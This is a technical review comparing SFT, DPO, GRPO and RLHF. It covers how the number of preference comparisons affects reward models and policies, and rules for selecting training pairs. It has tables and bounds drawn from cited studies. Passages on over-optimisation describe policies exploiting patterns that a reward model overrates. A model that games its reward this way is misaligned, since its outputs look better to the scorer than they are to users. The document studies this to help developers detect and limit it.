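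In one experiment, an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy were trained from the same SFT model on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. The reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell. This supports training a reward model when labels are scarce, although the experiment measured the quality of the rewards and not of the final answers.

### Model size and answer format

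The ranking of methods can also change with policy size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's school-level problems. SFT used the reference solutions, and the preference methods used pairs of the models' own answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
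| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run |

SimPO goes from last to first, and Li concludes that results at 3 billion parameters or below don't predict those at 7 billion. But the scoring accepted only answers in a set format, which accounts for most of the apparent reversal. Under a more lenient rule, SimPO's score at 7 billion falls by 4.9 points to about 80.9%, and SFT's rises by 3.9 points to about 80.3%. SFT still loses the large lead over SimPO that it had at 1.5 billion. The rule made an even bigger difference to the 3-billion model before training, which scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one.

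Li also compared 20 versions of the DPO loss at 1.5 billion parameters and found none significantly better than the original. The versions may still differ, because with five runs each, even a lead of 4.1 points was not significant after correction for multiple tests. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points, although Raheja and Pochhi recommend it as the default for most developers. On the harder MATH problems, the five methods tested differed by only about half a point, so a method that does best on its training task may have little advantage on other tasks.

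### When SFT is enough

SFT beat every offline preference method in Li's comparison at 1.5 billion parameters. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the same trend for data, with SFT giving the best results when there are few examples and preference training becoming more worthwhile as the budget grows.

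Their own experiments divided up to 15,000 examples between SFT and either DPO or GRPO. For models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits usually scored within 10% of the best, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact split. They suggest trying five splits on a small model with the full data budget and taking the middle of the range that works. On a larger model, that split scored within 5% of the best in 94.3% of cases. Since so many splits are acceptable, an arbitrary even split might often do nearly as well. In mathematics, DPO without any SFT consistently did worse than the other splits. Results with fewer than 5,000 examples were too noisy for them to analyse.

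*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a clear exception to the trend in favour of SFT, measured by the percentage of MATH problems solved after training on different numbers of examples.

| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44 | 61 | 72 |
| DPO | 67–71 | 74 | 78 |
| GRPO | 49 | 70 | 48 |

DPO's lead is largest with the fewest examples, so the number of examples alone isn't enough to choose between SFT and preference training. A small trial can also mislead, as GRPO is close to DPO at 500 examples but 30 points behind at 7,500. The paper attributes the fall to groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, from which GRPO learns nothing. DeepSeek used GRPO successfully on about 144,000 questions, so the fall may be specific to this setup.

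The choice also depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. SFT is a natural fit when the model doesn't yet know how to do the task, while training on comparisons helps when it has to choose between two plausible answers, for example when a supplied document contradicts what it learned in pre-training. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) found that SFT on examples of such conflicts improved answering from the document by about 6 percentage points, while GRPO helped little and DPO helped most.

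Running SFT on the preferred answers alone is a useful test before using DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on that of the rejected ones. If SFT gives almost the same result, the developer can avoid paying for more comparisons.

### SFT and reinforcement learning for tool calls

The widest recent test across model sizes concerns tool calls, in which a model names a software function and supplies the right arguments. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three datasets of about 9,700 to 56,400 examples. A program set the reward for GRPO without using preferences, giving up to 0.2 for a valid format, 0.3 for the right function names and 0.5 for the right arguments. The study is therefore evidence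 about reinforcement learning in general, and it didn't include DPO.

On test examples from the training dataset, SFT with LoRA was best in 15 of 18 cases. Using half the data for SFT and the other half for GRPO was best in only one. On the largest dataset, SFT's lead over GRPO shrank from 6.4 points for the smallest model to 2.9 for the largest. The study can't show how the amount of data affects the choice, because the datasets differ in content as well as size.

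SFT's success depended on LoRA. At 4 billion parameters, the only size at which full fine-tuning was tested, full SFT scored 80.4% on the largest dataset, compared with 88.0% for SFT with LoRA and 83.3% for GRPO. Full SFT also came last on the other two datasets.

GRPO did better on unfamiliar data. By the study's count, it was best in 29 of 54 transfer tests, but 18 of the 54 used models trained on a mixture that included the test dataset. In the other 36, GRPO was best in 25 and led SFT by an average of 1.4 points. Despite this average lead, three of the six GRPO models trained on ToolACE, the smallest dataset, scored 18 to 34 points below their SFT counterparts on the largest dataset.

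### Costs

| Method | Models in memory | Answers generated in training | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | None | Example answers |
| Offline DPO | Policy, and the reference model unless its probabilities are stored | None | Comparisons |
| Online DPO | Policy, reference model, reward model | Two or more per prompt | Comparisons for the reward model |
| GRPO | Policy, reference model, reward model | A group per prompt, often 4 to 64 | Comparisons for the reward model |
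| PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model, value model | One or more per prompt | Comparisons for the reward model |

Raheja and Pochhi estimate that training with DPO costs about 1.5 times as much as SFT, and training with PPO 4 to 8 times as much. The ratio varies a lot in practice. In Li's experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO took about six times as long as SFT and used two GPUs instead of one. Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 high-end GPUs to train an 8-billion-parameter model online, more than many developers have access to.

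Human-written labels, however, usually cost far more than the computation. Wang and colleagues estimate $0.50 to $1 for a human label and $0.0003 for training an 8-billion-parameter model on one DPO example with LoRA. For 10,000 pairs, that is at least $5,000 for labels and $3 for training. Even a method that cost a hundred times as much to run would add only about $300. These figures leave out failed runs and engineers' time, which add more to the cost of RLHF because it has more parts to tune. At about $0.001 each, 10,000 machine-written labels would cost only $10, and the cost of computation would matter much more.

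### Current practice

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted method of preference training, because it is simple and efficient and many open datasets of preference pairs exist. These reasons concern convenience, and DPO's popularity is not evidence that it produces better models. GRPO has been adopted mainly for models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, where programs can check many of the answers.

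Developers often combine the methods. The data released with Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, include SFT examples, preference pairs and prompts with verifiable rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on both mathematics with checked answers and chat scored by a reward model in the same run improved both skills. Developers can therefore choose between DPO and reinforcement learning separately for each part of the data.

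| Conditions | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Good example answers, and a model that can't yet do the task | SFT |
| Fixed pairs, little memory and no reliable reward model | Offline DPO, compared with SFT on the preferred answers |
| A reliable reward model, or labels for new answers between rounds | Semi-online or online DPO, or GRPO |
| Few comparisons, a simple preference and enough computing power | RLHF, with a check of the reward model on held-out pairs |
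| Answers that a program can check, some of which the model already gets right | GRPO or online DPO with a verifiable reward |

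## Deciding how many comparisons to collect

More comparisons usually make a reward model more accurate, but each doubling adds only one to a few percentage points, and the policy's gains shrink as the dataset grows. Studies of dataset size are hard to compare because some count comparisons and others count the prompts used to train the policy.

### Reward-model accuracy

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH comparisons. Each model saw each comparison once, so its accuracy partway through the run shows roughly what a smaller dataset would have achieved. For the comparisons about helpfulness, they fitted

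accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P/10^11) + 0.015 × log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons.

The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. Doubling D adds 1.0 percentage points to accuracy if the logarithm is natural and 0.45 if its base is 10. The natural logarithm seems more likely, because *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an estimate of 1.1% per doubling for Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries. On that assumption, a reward model with 52 billion parameters would reach an accuracy of 67.4% with 5,000 comparisons, 69.5% with 20,000 and 71.5% with 80,000. Reaching 80% would take more than 22 million. Some of the remaining errors would probably persist however many comparisons were collected, because annotators often disagree.

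Doubling the reward model's size adds about half a point, so doubling the number of comparisons helps about as much as making the reward model a little over four times as large. But the formula does not hold for other data. On the comparisons of summaries, accuracy jumped between models of a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues could not find a simple trend. They suggest this may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries.

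Shen, Sharma and Qin compared four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs, using reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. SafeRLHF, a collection of comparisons about safety, showed the largest gain from each doubling of the data, at 2.4% to 4.7%. On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones did. A developer who measures the gain on a small reward model will therefore tend to overestimate the gain for a large one.

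They also measured how much of each dataset a reward model needs to reach 95% of its final accuracy. It needed only 10% to 25% of the pairs in HH-RLHF but at least half of those in SafeRLHF, which they take as a sign that SafeRLHF contains less repetition. The absolute numbers are closer, at 14,000 to 35,000 of the 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and at least 15,000 or so from SafeRLHF. The threshold is also lenient. If the final accuracy is 70%, the threshold is 66.5%, and random guessing would already score 50%, which is 71% of the final accuracy.

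The number of pairs mattered even less on RewardBench, a set of tests that covers several kinds of task. For most datasets and tasks, adding pairs did not raise the score and sometimes lowered it. In one case, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen, Sharma and Qin do not say which kind of task this was, but it was probably safety, where SafeRLHF was ahead at every size. Of the four datasets, HH-RLHF was best on reasoning and UltraFeedback was best on chat. So a developer who needs a reward model for one purpose can do better with a small dataset collected for that purpose than with a much larger one collected for another.

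### More prompts

Once the reward model exists, a developer can extend the RLHF run with new prompts without collecting more labels. The extra training seems to help only for a while. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout, but scores on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then hardly moved.

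Sampling more answers to each prompt also had a limited effect. The table gives the model's average score on five benchmarks after PPO. Its average before PPO was 50.7.

| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Here a larger reward model with four answers did better than the smaller one with sixteen. Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter one. This may partly be because the larger policy's higher starting scores left less room to improve.

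Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added five million new prompts to an original one million, but the results did not improve. They peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. The reward model scored each answer against a reference answer, and on about 90% of the new prompts it rated the policy's answer higher. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that the reward model overrated.

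They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which did help. Raising the share to 20% or 50% made the results worse again. This is weaker evidence against large prompt sets than it looks, because each increase changed the kind of prompt as well as the number, adding prompts with higher scores on which the reward model was easier to exploit. But both experiments suggest that the reward model is the bottleneck. If its errors stay the same, more prompts mostly give the policy more opportunities to exploit them, and the money is better spent on comparisons.

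How a developer spreads the labels over prompts also matters. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. About 55,000 labelled solutions could cover all the questions with five solutions each, or an eighth of them with 40 each. Among datasets of equal size, those with more questions consistently gave better reward models. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so this is only indirect evidence about human preferences, but it agrees with the experience with InstructGPT, where many pairs from one ranking added little.

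### An upper limit on the gain

Gao and colleagues found a formula for how the gold reward depends on the KL divergence, but no clean one for how it depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues argue that the gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the upper limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

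The argument uses a simplified world. There is a large stock of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy sees the results of M comparisons and then picks a suitable answer. If Δ is the amount by which its average reward exceeds μ, then

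Δ ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K follows from a general inequality about KL divergence. For any positive number t, t × Δ is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t × (reward − μ)) under the starting policy. For normally distributed rewards, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that has to stay close to the reference model cannot pick rare, excellent answers often enough to raise its average reward by more than this.

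The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives an average reward of μ. At best, the policy chooses the highest-reward answer among the compared answers that suit the prompt, of which there are at most 2pM on average. The average maximum of n draws from a normal distribution rises very slowly with n. It is 1.54σ above the mean for 10 draws, 2.51σ for 100 and 3.24σ for 1,000, and is never more than σ√(2 log n) above it. Replacing n with 1 + 2pM gives the limit, where the 1 covers prompts for which no compared answer is suitable.

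For example, suppose that one answer in a hundred suits a given prompt.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain, in units of σ | KL divergence needed to allow that gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.26 | 2.6 |
| 6,000 | 3.10 | 4.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.77 | 7.1 |
| 600,000 | 4.33 | 9.4 |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons always justifies raising the KL limit by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. In best-of-N sampling, where the KL divergence is close to log N − 1, N can therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

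Aouad and colleagues also show that a bound with a different shape could not be much lower. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and so rank them all. The policy can then pick the best suitable one. Because the logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm of the original number, the gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2 when M and K are large. Noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model change the constant but not the shape.

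The weak point of this limit is its assumption that rewards are independent, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise. Once one has learned a simple rule, such as a preference for answers that end with a source, further comparisons add nothing. A real curve can therefore rise faster than the limit and then flatten completely.

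### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and used them for best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For each reward model they recorded the gain at the best N.

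They then fitted a + b × f(M) for several functions f. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each fit explains. "Noisy" labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

| Reward model | Labels | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
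| 1.7 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4 billion parameters | Exact | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The results rule out growth as fast as √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M. The two fit about equally well for the smallest reward model, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. With exact labels and the two larger models, √log M fits significantly better, though each fit used only ten reward models.

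The two functions are hard to tell apart because they barely differ over this range. The next table shows what percentage of the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons each function assigns to smaller and larger datasets. These percentages are the same for any values of a and b.

| Comparisons | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 29% | 26% | 6% |
| 30,000 | 67% | 63% | 28% |
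| 300,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3,000,000 | 130% | 137% | 326% |

Going from 3,000 comparisons to 30,000 gives 37% of that gain under either logarithmic formula, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 gives 33% or 37%, depending on the formula. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human label costs $0.50 to $1. At that price, the first step costs $13,500 to $27,000, and the second costs ten times as much for the same improvement or a little less. This is a strong case for stopping at tens of thousands of comparisons, or sooner, unless the model will have a great many users.

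The good fit doesn't really confirm the theorem, because the answers in the test were new. In the simplified world, a policy gains nothing by choosing among answers that nobody has compared, so all the improvement in the experiment came from generalisation, which the theorem leaves out. The formula is better seen as a pattern in the data that the theory happened to suggest.

The researchers also increased M in an unusual way, by adding prompts that each came with a full 300 pairs. The 600 comparisons used to train one reward model therefore covered only two prompts, while the largest dataset covered 1,000. The curve might equally well describe the effect of more prompts. Typical preference datasets have one or a few pairs per prompt, and if Hou and colleagues' result about varied questions applies here, 5,000 comparisons on 5,000 prompts should be much more useful than 5,000 comparisons on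 17.

Other features of the set-up make the measured gains a best case. The labels came from a model with a consistent scale of quality, and even the noisy labels lacked the biases and disagreements of human annotators. The researchers chose the best N using the gold reward, which a developer does not have. They also did not train a policy. They checked the result with a second method that gives more weight to answers with high reward-model scores, but this too used only answers that the starting model wrote. In PPO or GRPO, the policy can learn to write answers that the starting model would almost never produce, and reward models are wrong most often on those answers.

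Without a gold reward, a developer can find a sensible KL limit by splitting the comparisons. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on each half of their data, then trained the policy against one and used the other only to score the results. The two models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of over-optimisation. By the formula above, halving the data lowers the justified KL limit by only log 2, or about 0.7. But the test can't detect errors that both reward models share, such as a preference for long answers.

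### More pairs in DPO

In offline DPO, each additional pair also trains the policy further, which can do harm. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops training on a pair once the preferred answer is ahead by a fixed margin. In place of the gold reward, they used the models' win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

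With a weak KL penalty, the models typically did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while the KL divergence continued to rise. The smallest model began to get worse almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline.

The other three quarters of the pairs may still be useful. Within one run, the number of training steps grows with the number of pairs, and the extra steps may cause the damage. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with the square root of the KL divergence as its only variable, also fits these win rates, including those from the middle of a run. A quadratic in the same variable fits about as well. These fits suggest that the distance from the reference model matters more than the number of pairs. A developer with four times as many pairs could keep that distance the same by using a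 higher β or a lower learning rate, and might then benefit from the extra data.

In the same experiments, win rate for DPO and SLiC models had little or no relation to either DPO loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward. IPO models showed a weak relation, but only because larger models were better on both measures. So even if the loss on preference pairs follows a smooth curve as the dataset grows, extending that curve does not predict whether the answers will improve.

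Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, approach the problem from theory and ask how many comparisons a model needs when it has to learn many different values. They presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 under the title *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*. Their model has C concepts, such as being averse to risk. For each concept there are Q statements that fit it and Q that don't, which makes 2CQ comparisons, and the policy learns to give the preferred one-token reply to each statement. After a limited amount of training, the share of new comparisons that it gets wrong is, with high probability, at most

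2 × C × Q² × exp(−Q^(1/4)/6)

This requires, among other things, that the model represents different concepts along perpendicular directions and that statements about the same concept lie close together. Im and Li found that the directions are approximately perpendicular in Llama-2-7B.

The bound shrinks faster than any power law when Q is very large. However, an error rate can't exceed 1, and with a single concept the formula gives a value below 1 only when Q exceeds 5.6 billion. This version therefore can't help anybody choose the size of a dataset, though the paper's appendix has a tighter one. The bound's dependence on C is more informative. Keeping the bound constant as C grows takes only a slight increase in Q, so the total number of comparisons should grow roughly in proportion to the number of concepts.

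An experiment by Im and Li supports the direction of this effect. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on statements from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. With more personas, the gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers grew more slowly, on both the training data and new statements. They compared the runs at the same number of steps, so the experiment shows that more varied preferences take longer to learn but does not test the formula. Every persona also used the same two answers, "Yes" and "No", whereas the theorem assumes that no two concepts share a pair of answers.

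### Differences from the supervised curve

In supervised fine-tuning, once a model has left the flat early phase, each doubling of the data removes about the same fraction of the loss that more data could still remove. If the exponent β is 0.25, that fraction is 16%. In Bai and colleagues' formula, each doubling adds the same number of percentage points of accuracy, while in the √log M formula, each doubling adds slightly less than the one before. Both formulas rise without limit, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so neither can be right for unlimited data.

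Over the range tested so far, these logarithmic curves might be part of a power law with a small exponent. The two would look alike because M^(−β) is approximately 1 − β log M when β log M is small. Aouad and colleagues compared their formula only with log M, √M and M, which all grow without limit, so their fits don't show whether a curve that levels off would have done as well. The distinction hardly matters for a developer with 5,000 comparisons who is considering 20,000, but it matters a great deal for a forecast that reaches a hundred times beyond the trial data.

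A more serious difference is that the supervised law has one variable once the model and training recipe are fixed, while the result of preference training depends on at least two, the number of comparisons and the KL divergence. More comparisons help only if the policy moves far enough to use them, and it needs enough comparisons to benefit from moving further. A supervised trial on a small sample gives one point on the curve, but an RLHF trial does so only after the developer has found the best KL limit for that sample, by generating answers at several limits and having people or a trusted model judge them. The best limit for the full dataset will be different. If every trial run uses the same β and number of steps, the results could easily reflect over-optimisation in the small runs and too little optimisation in the large ones.

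The accuracy of the reward model is easier to forecast, since it rises fairly regularly with the number of comparisons. A developer can train reward models on different fractions of the existing comparisons and see whether accuracy is still rising before paying for more. The fractions need to be far apart. With 500 held-out pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a one-point gain from a single doubling would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Going from one sixteenth of the data to all of it is four doublings, which should show a gain of about four points.

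## Deciding which comparisons to keep

Adding comparisons brings smaller and smaller gains, so a developer might do as well by training on only the most useful ones. A rule for choosing them should at least beat a random subset of the same size, or the effort of scoring the pairs is wasted. Beating the full dataset is weaker evidence that the rule works, because a smaller set also means fewer training steps, and a model can get worse when DPO runs too long. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on Reddit summaries. Its win rate was 46.5% after training on 2,000 random pairs and 36.8% after training on the full dataset.

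### How the scores work

The simplest score is the reward margin, a reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. A negative margin means that the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, contrary to the label.

The implicit gap is the same difference calculated from DPO's implicit rewards, so it needs no reward model, but it does need a model already trained with DPO and that model's reference model.

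Deng and colleagues use both scores and keep the pairs with the largest margins. To get the implicit gap cheaply, they train a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 random pairs. They then clip each margin m to a range from L to U and turn it into a probability that the label is right, p = (m − L)/(U − L). The combined score is

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, P is 0.97. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, P is 0.5, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank highly. The reasoning for keeping pairs with large margins is that labelling errors pull the learned difference in rewards towards zero, and these pairs are less likely to be mislabelled.

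Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, do the opposite and keep the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps, which they regard as the hardest. They argue that DPO's gradient gives these pairs more weight. But the gaps come from a separate, already trained scoring model. In the model about to be trained, every gap starts at zero, so all pairs initially have the same weight. The ranking also uses the signed gap, so it first selects pairs where the scoring model favours the rejected answer. Some of those pairs are difficult, and others are probably mislabelled.

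An influence score estimates whether training on a pair would lower the loss on held-out pairs. It is the dot product of two gradients:

influence = ∇(loss on held-out pairs) · ∇(loss on this pair)

If the held-out gradient is (1, 1), a pair with gradient (2, 1) has an influence of 3, and a small training step on it lowers the held-out loss. A pair with gradient (−1, 0) has an influence of −1, and a small step on it raises that loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, divided 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on separate test pairs. Training on the highest third lowered it at first and then raised it, a sign of overfitting. Only the middle third lowered it steadily, so they keep pairs with medium influence.

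Computing these gradients for a 1-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on one high-end GPU. The practical version takes five minutes because it needs no gradients. It keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on two substitute measures. The first is the implicit gap. The second is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a second model trained on the held-out pairs.

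A fourth score applies when annotators rate several aspects of an answer separately. One answer may be more helpful and the other more truthful, and a single label hides this conflict. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure the conflict with a score called preference divergence. They keep the pairs with the most negative values, presumably those where the aspects agree.

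### Gains over random selection

The table gives gains in percentage points on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a language model compares two answers.

| Pairs kept | Share kept | Gain over random | Gain over the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest combined margins | 10% | 4.9 to 10.1 | 1.4 to 4.1 |
| Smallest implicit gaps | 10% | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Middle range of the influence substitutes | 52% to 64% | 7.4 to 12.0 | 7.7 to 11.7 |

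The last row can't be compared with the others because it shows win rates against each model's own SFT version, while the first two rows use a fixed set of answers from a GPT-4 model. The large-margin results come from Llama-3-8B, in base and instruction-tuned form, on two versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs. The small-gap results come from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on four datasets. The influence results come from five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback.

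The gains from keeping comparisons with small gaps are weak evidence, because with 805 instructions each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. All four gains over random selection are positive, though, and the same rule beat random selection for training reward models by 1.3 to 4.0 points on RewardBench. The full set still had a higher overall RewardBench score than the selected tenth on three of the four datasets. On the Skywork dataset, reasoning accuracy fell from 83.5% with the full set to 61.4% with the selected tenth.

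The method based on conflicts between aspects kept as little as 30% of the data and consistently gave better results than training on all of it. This result does not separate the benefit of selecting data by the score from the effect of training for fewer steps.

Deng and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 pairs shows how unreliable a single score can be. The figures are win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

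| Pairs kept | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest reward-model margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Largest combined margins | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full set | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Selecting comparisons by reward-model margin did no better than random selection on HH, and selecting them by implicit gap did much worse than random on summaries. Combining the two measures worked on all three datasets.

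The row for the most negative gaps is hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' results, since their rule starts with those pairs. The scoring models may explain part of the difference. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on a sample of the same dataset, so a strongly negative gap suggests that a label conflicts with the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues used a model trained on other preferences, so its disagreement with a label is weaker evidence that the label is wrong. A developer who wants to try the small-gap rule should read a sample of the selected pairs first.

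It is also unclear whether a good subset for one model is good for another. The influence study found that the pairs selected for different models overlapped more within a model family than between families, and concluded that a pair's value depends on the model. But Deng and colleagues scored pairs with a small Llama model, and training on the tenth of the data they selected also beat training on the full set for Mistral-7B (26.0% against 18.0%) and Qwen2.5-7B (46.2% against 39.7%). The two were almost equal for Qwen2.5-14B.

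### The quality of the preferred answer

A large margin can mean that the preferred answer is very good or that the rejected one is very bad. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates the two by building sets of pairs from answers that a reward model had already scored. Better preferred answers raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the margin was held roughly constant, while a wider margin added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers were kept the same. Selecting large margins may therefore work partly because it tends to pick pairs with good preferred answers. A developer could test this by ranking pairs by the preferred answer's score alone.

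The paper's theory gives a reason for the pattern. If the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref × (π_w/π_l)^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this is π_w, and DPO teaches the policy to write answers like the preferred ones. The paper concludes that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve, but at the usual values of β the policy can be better on average than those answers, as long as good answers appear among them often enough. Suppose a good answer makes up 60% of the preferred answers and 40% of the rejected ones, and a single poor answer makes up the rest. At β = 1, the best policy gives the good answer 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the best policy gives the good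 answer more than 99.9% of the time.

### Building pairs from many samples

When a reward model supplies the labels, a developer can sample many answers to each prompt and choose which two to pair, usually the best and the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the number of samples from 5 to 200 and found that results with this pairing did not improve steadily, and got worse for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

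They then took seven of the 200 answers to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean reward μ and to one and two standard deviations σ on either side of it. These make 21 possible pairings, and they trained four models on each. The best results usually came from a preferred answer near μ + 2σ and a rejected answer near μ − 2σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the best with the worst. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6%.

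Pairing the best answer with the worst produced the lowest training loss but not the best policies. The worst of 200 answers may be so bad that rejecting it teaches the model little about its ordinary mistakes.

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend using the worst of five samples as the rejected answer and the best of all the samples as the preferred answer. With this rule, results improved as the number of samples grew, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but for normally distributed rewards it averages about μ − 1.2σ. The exact position may matter less than avoiding the extreme low end.

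### Where random selection does as well

Selection looks much less useful when the policy writes new answers during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with active preference learning in online DPO. Active preference learning first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, measured by the average negative log-probability of its answers. From those, it picks the pairs with the largest implicit gap in either direction. A judge model labels the chosen pairs, and both methods get the same number of labels.

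On prompts about harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had the higher win rate for all three models tested:

| Model | Random | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active selection did help in one respect, which was preserving accuracy on general benchmarks. With a weak reward model as the judge, some of the random runs on Llama and Gemma collapsed, and accuracy fell by an average of about 12 points, compared with less than one point with active selection. Each average covers only three runs, so one or two collapses have a large effect. Because Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, their result may not extend to other methods or larger models.

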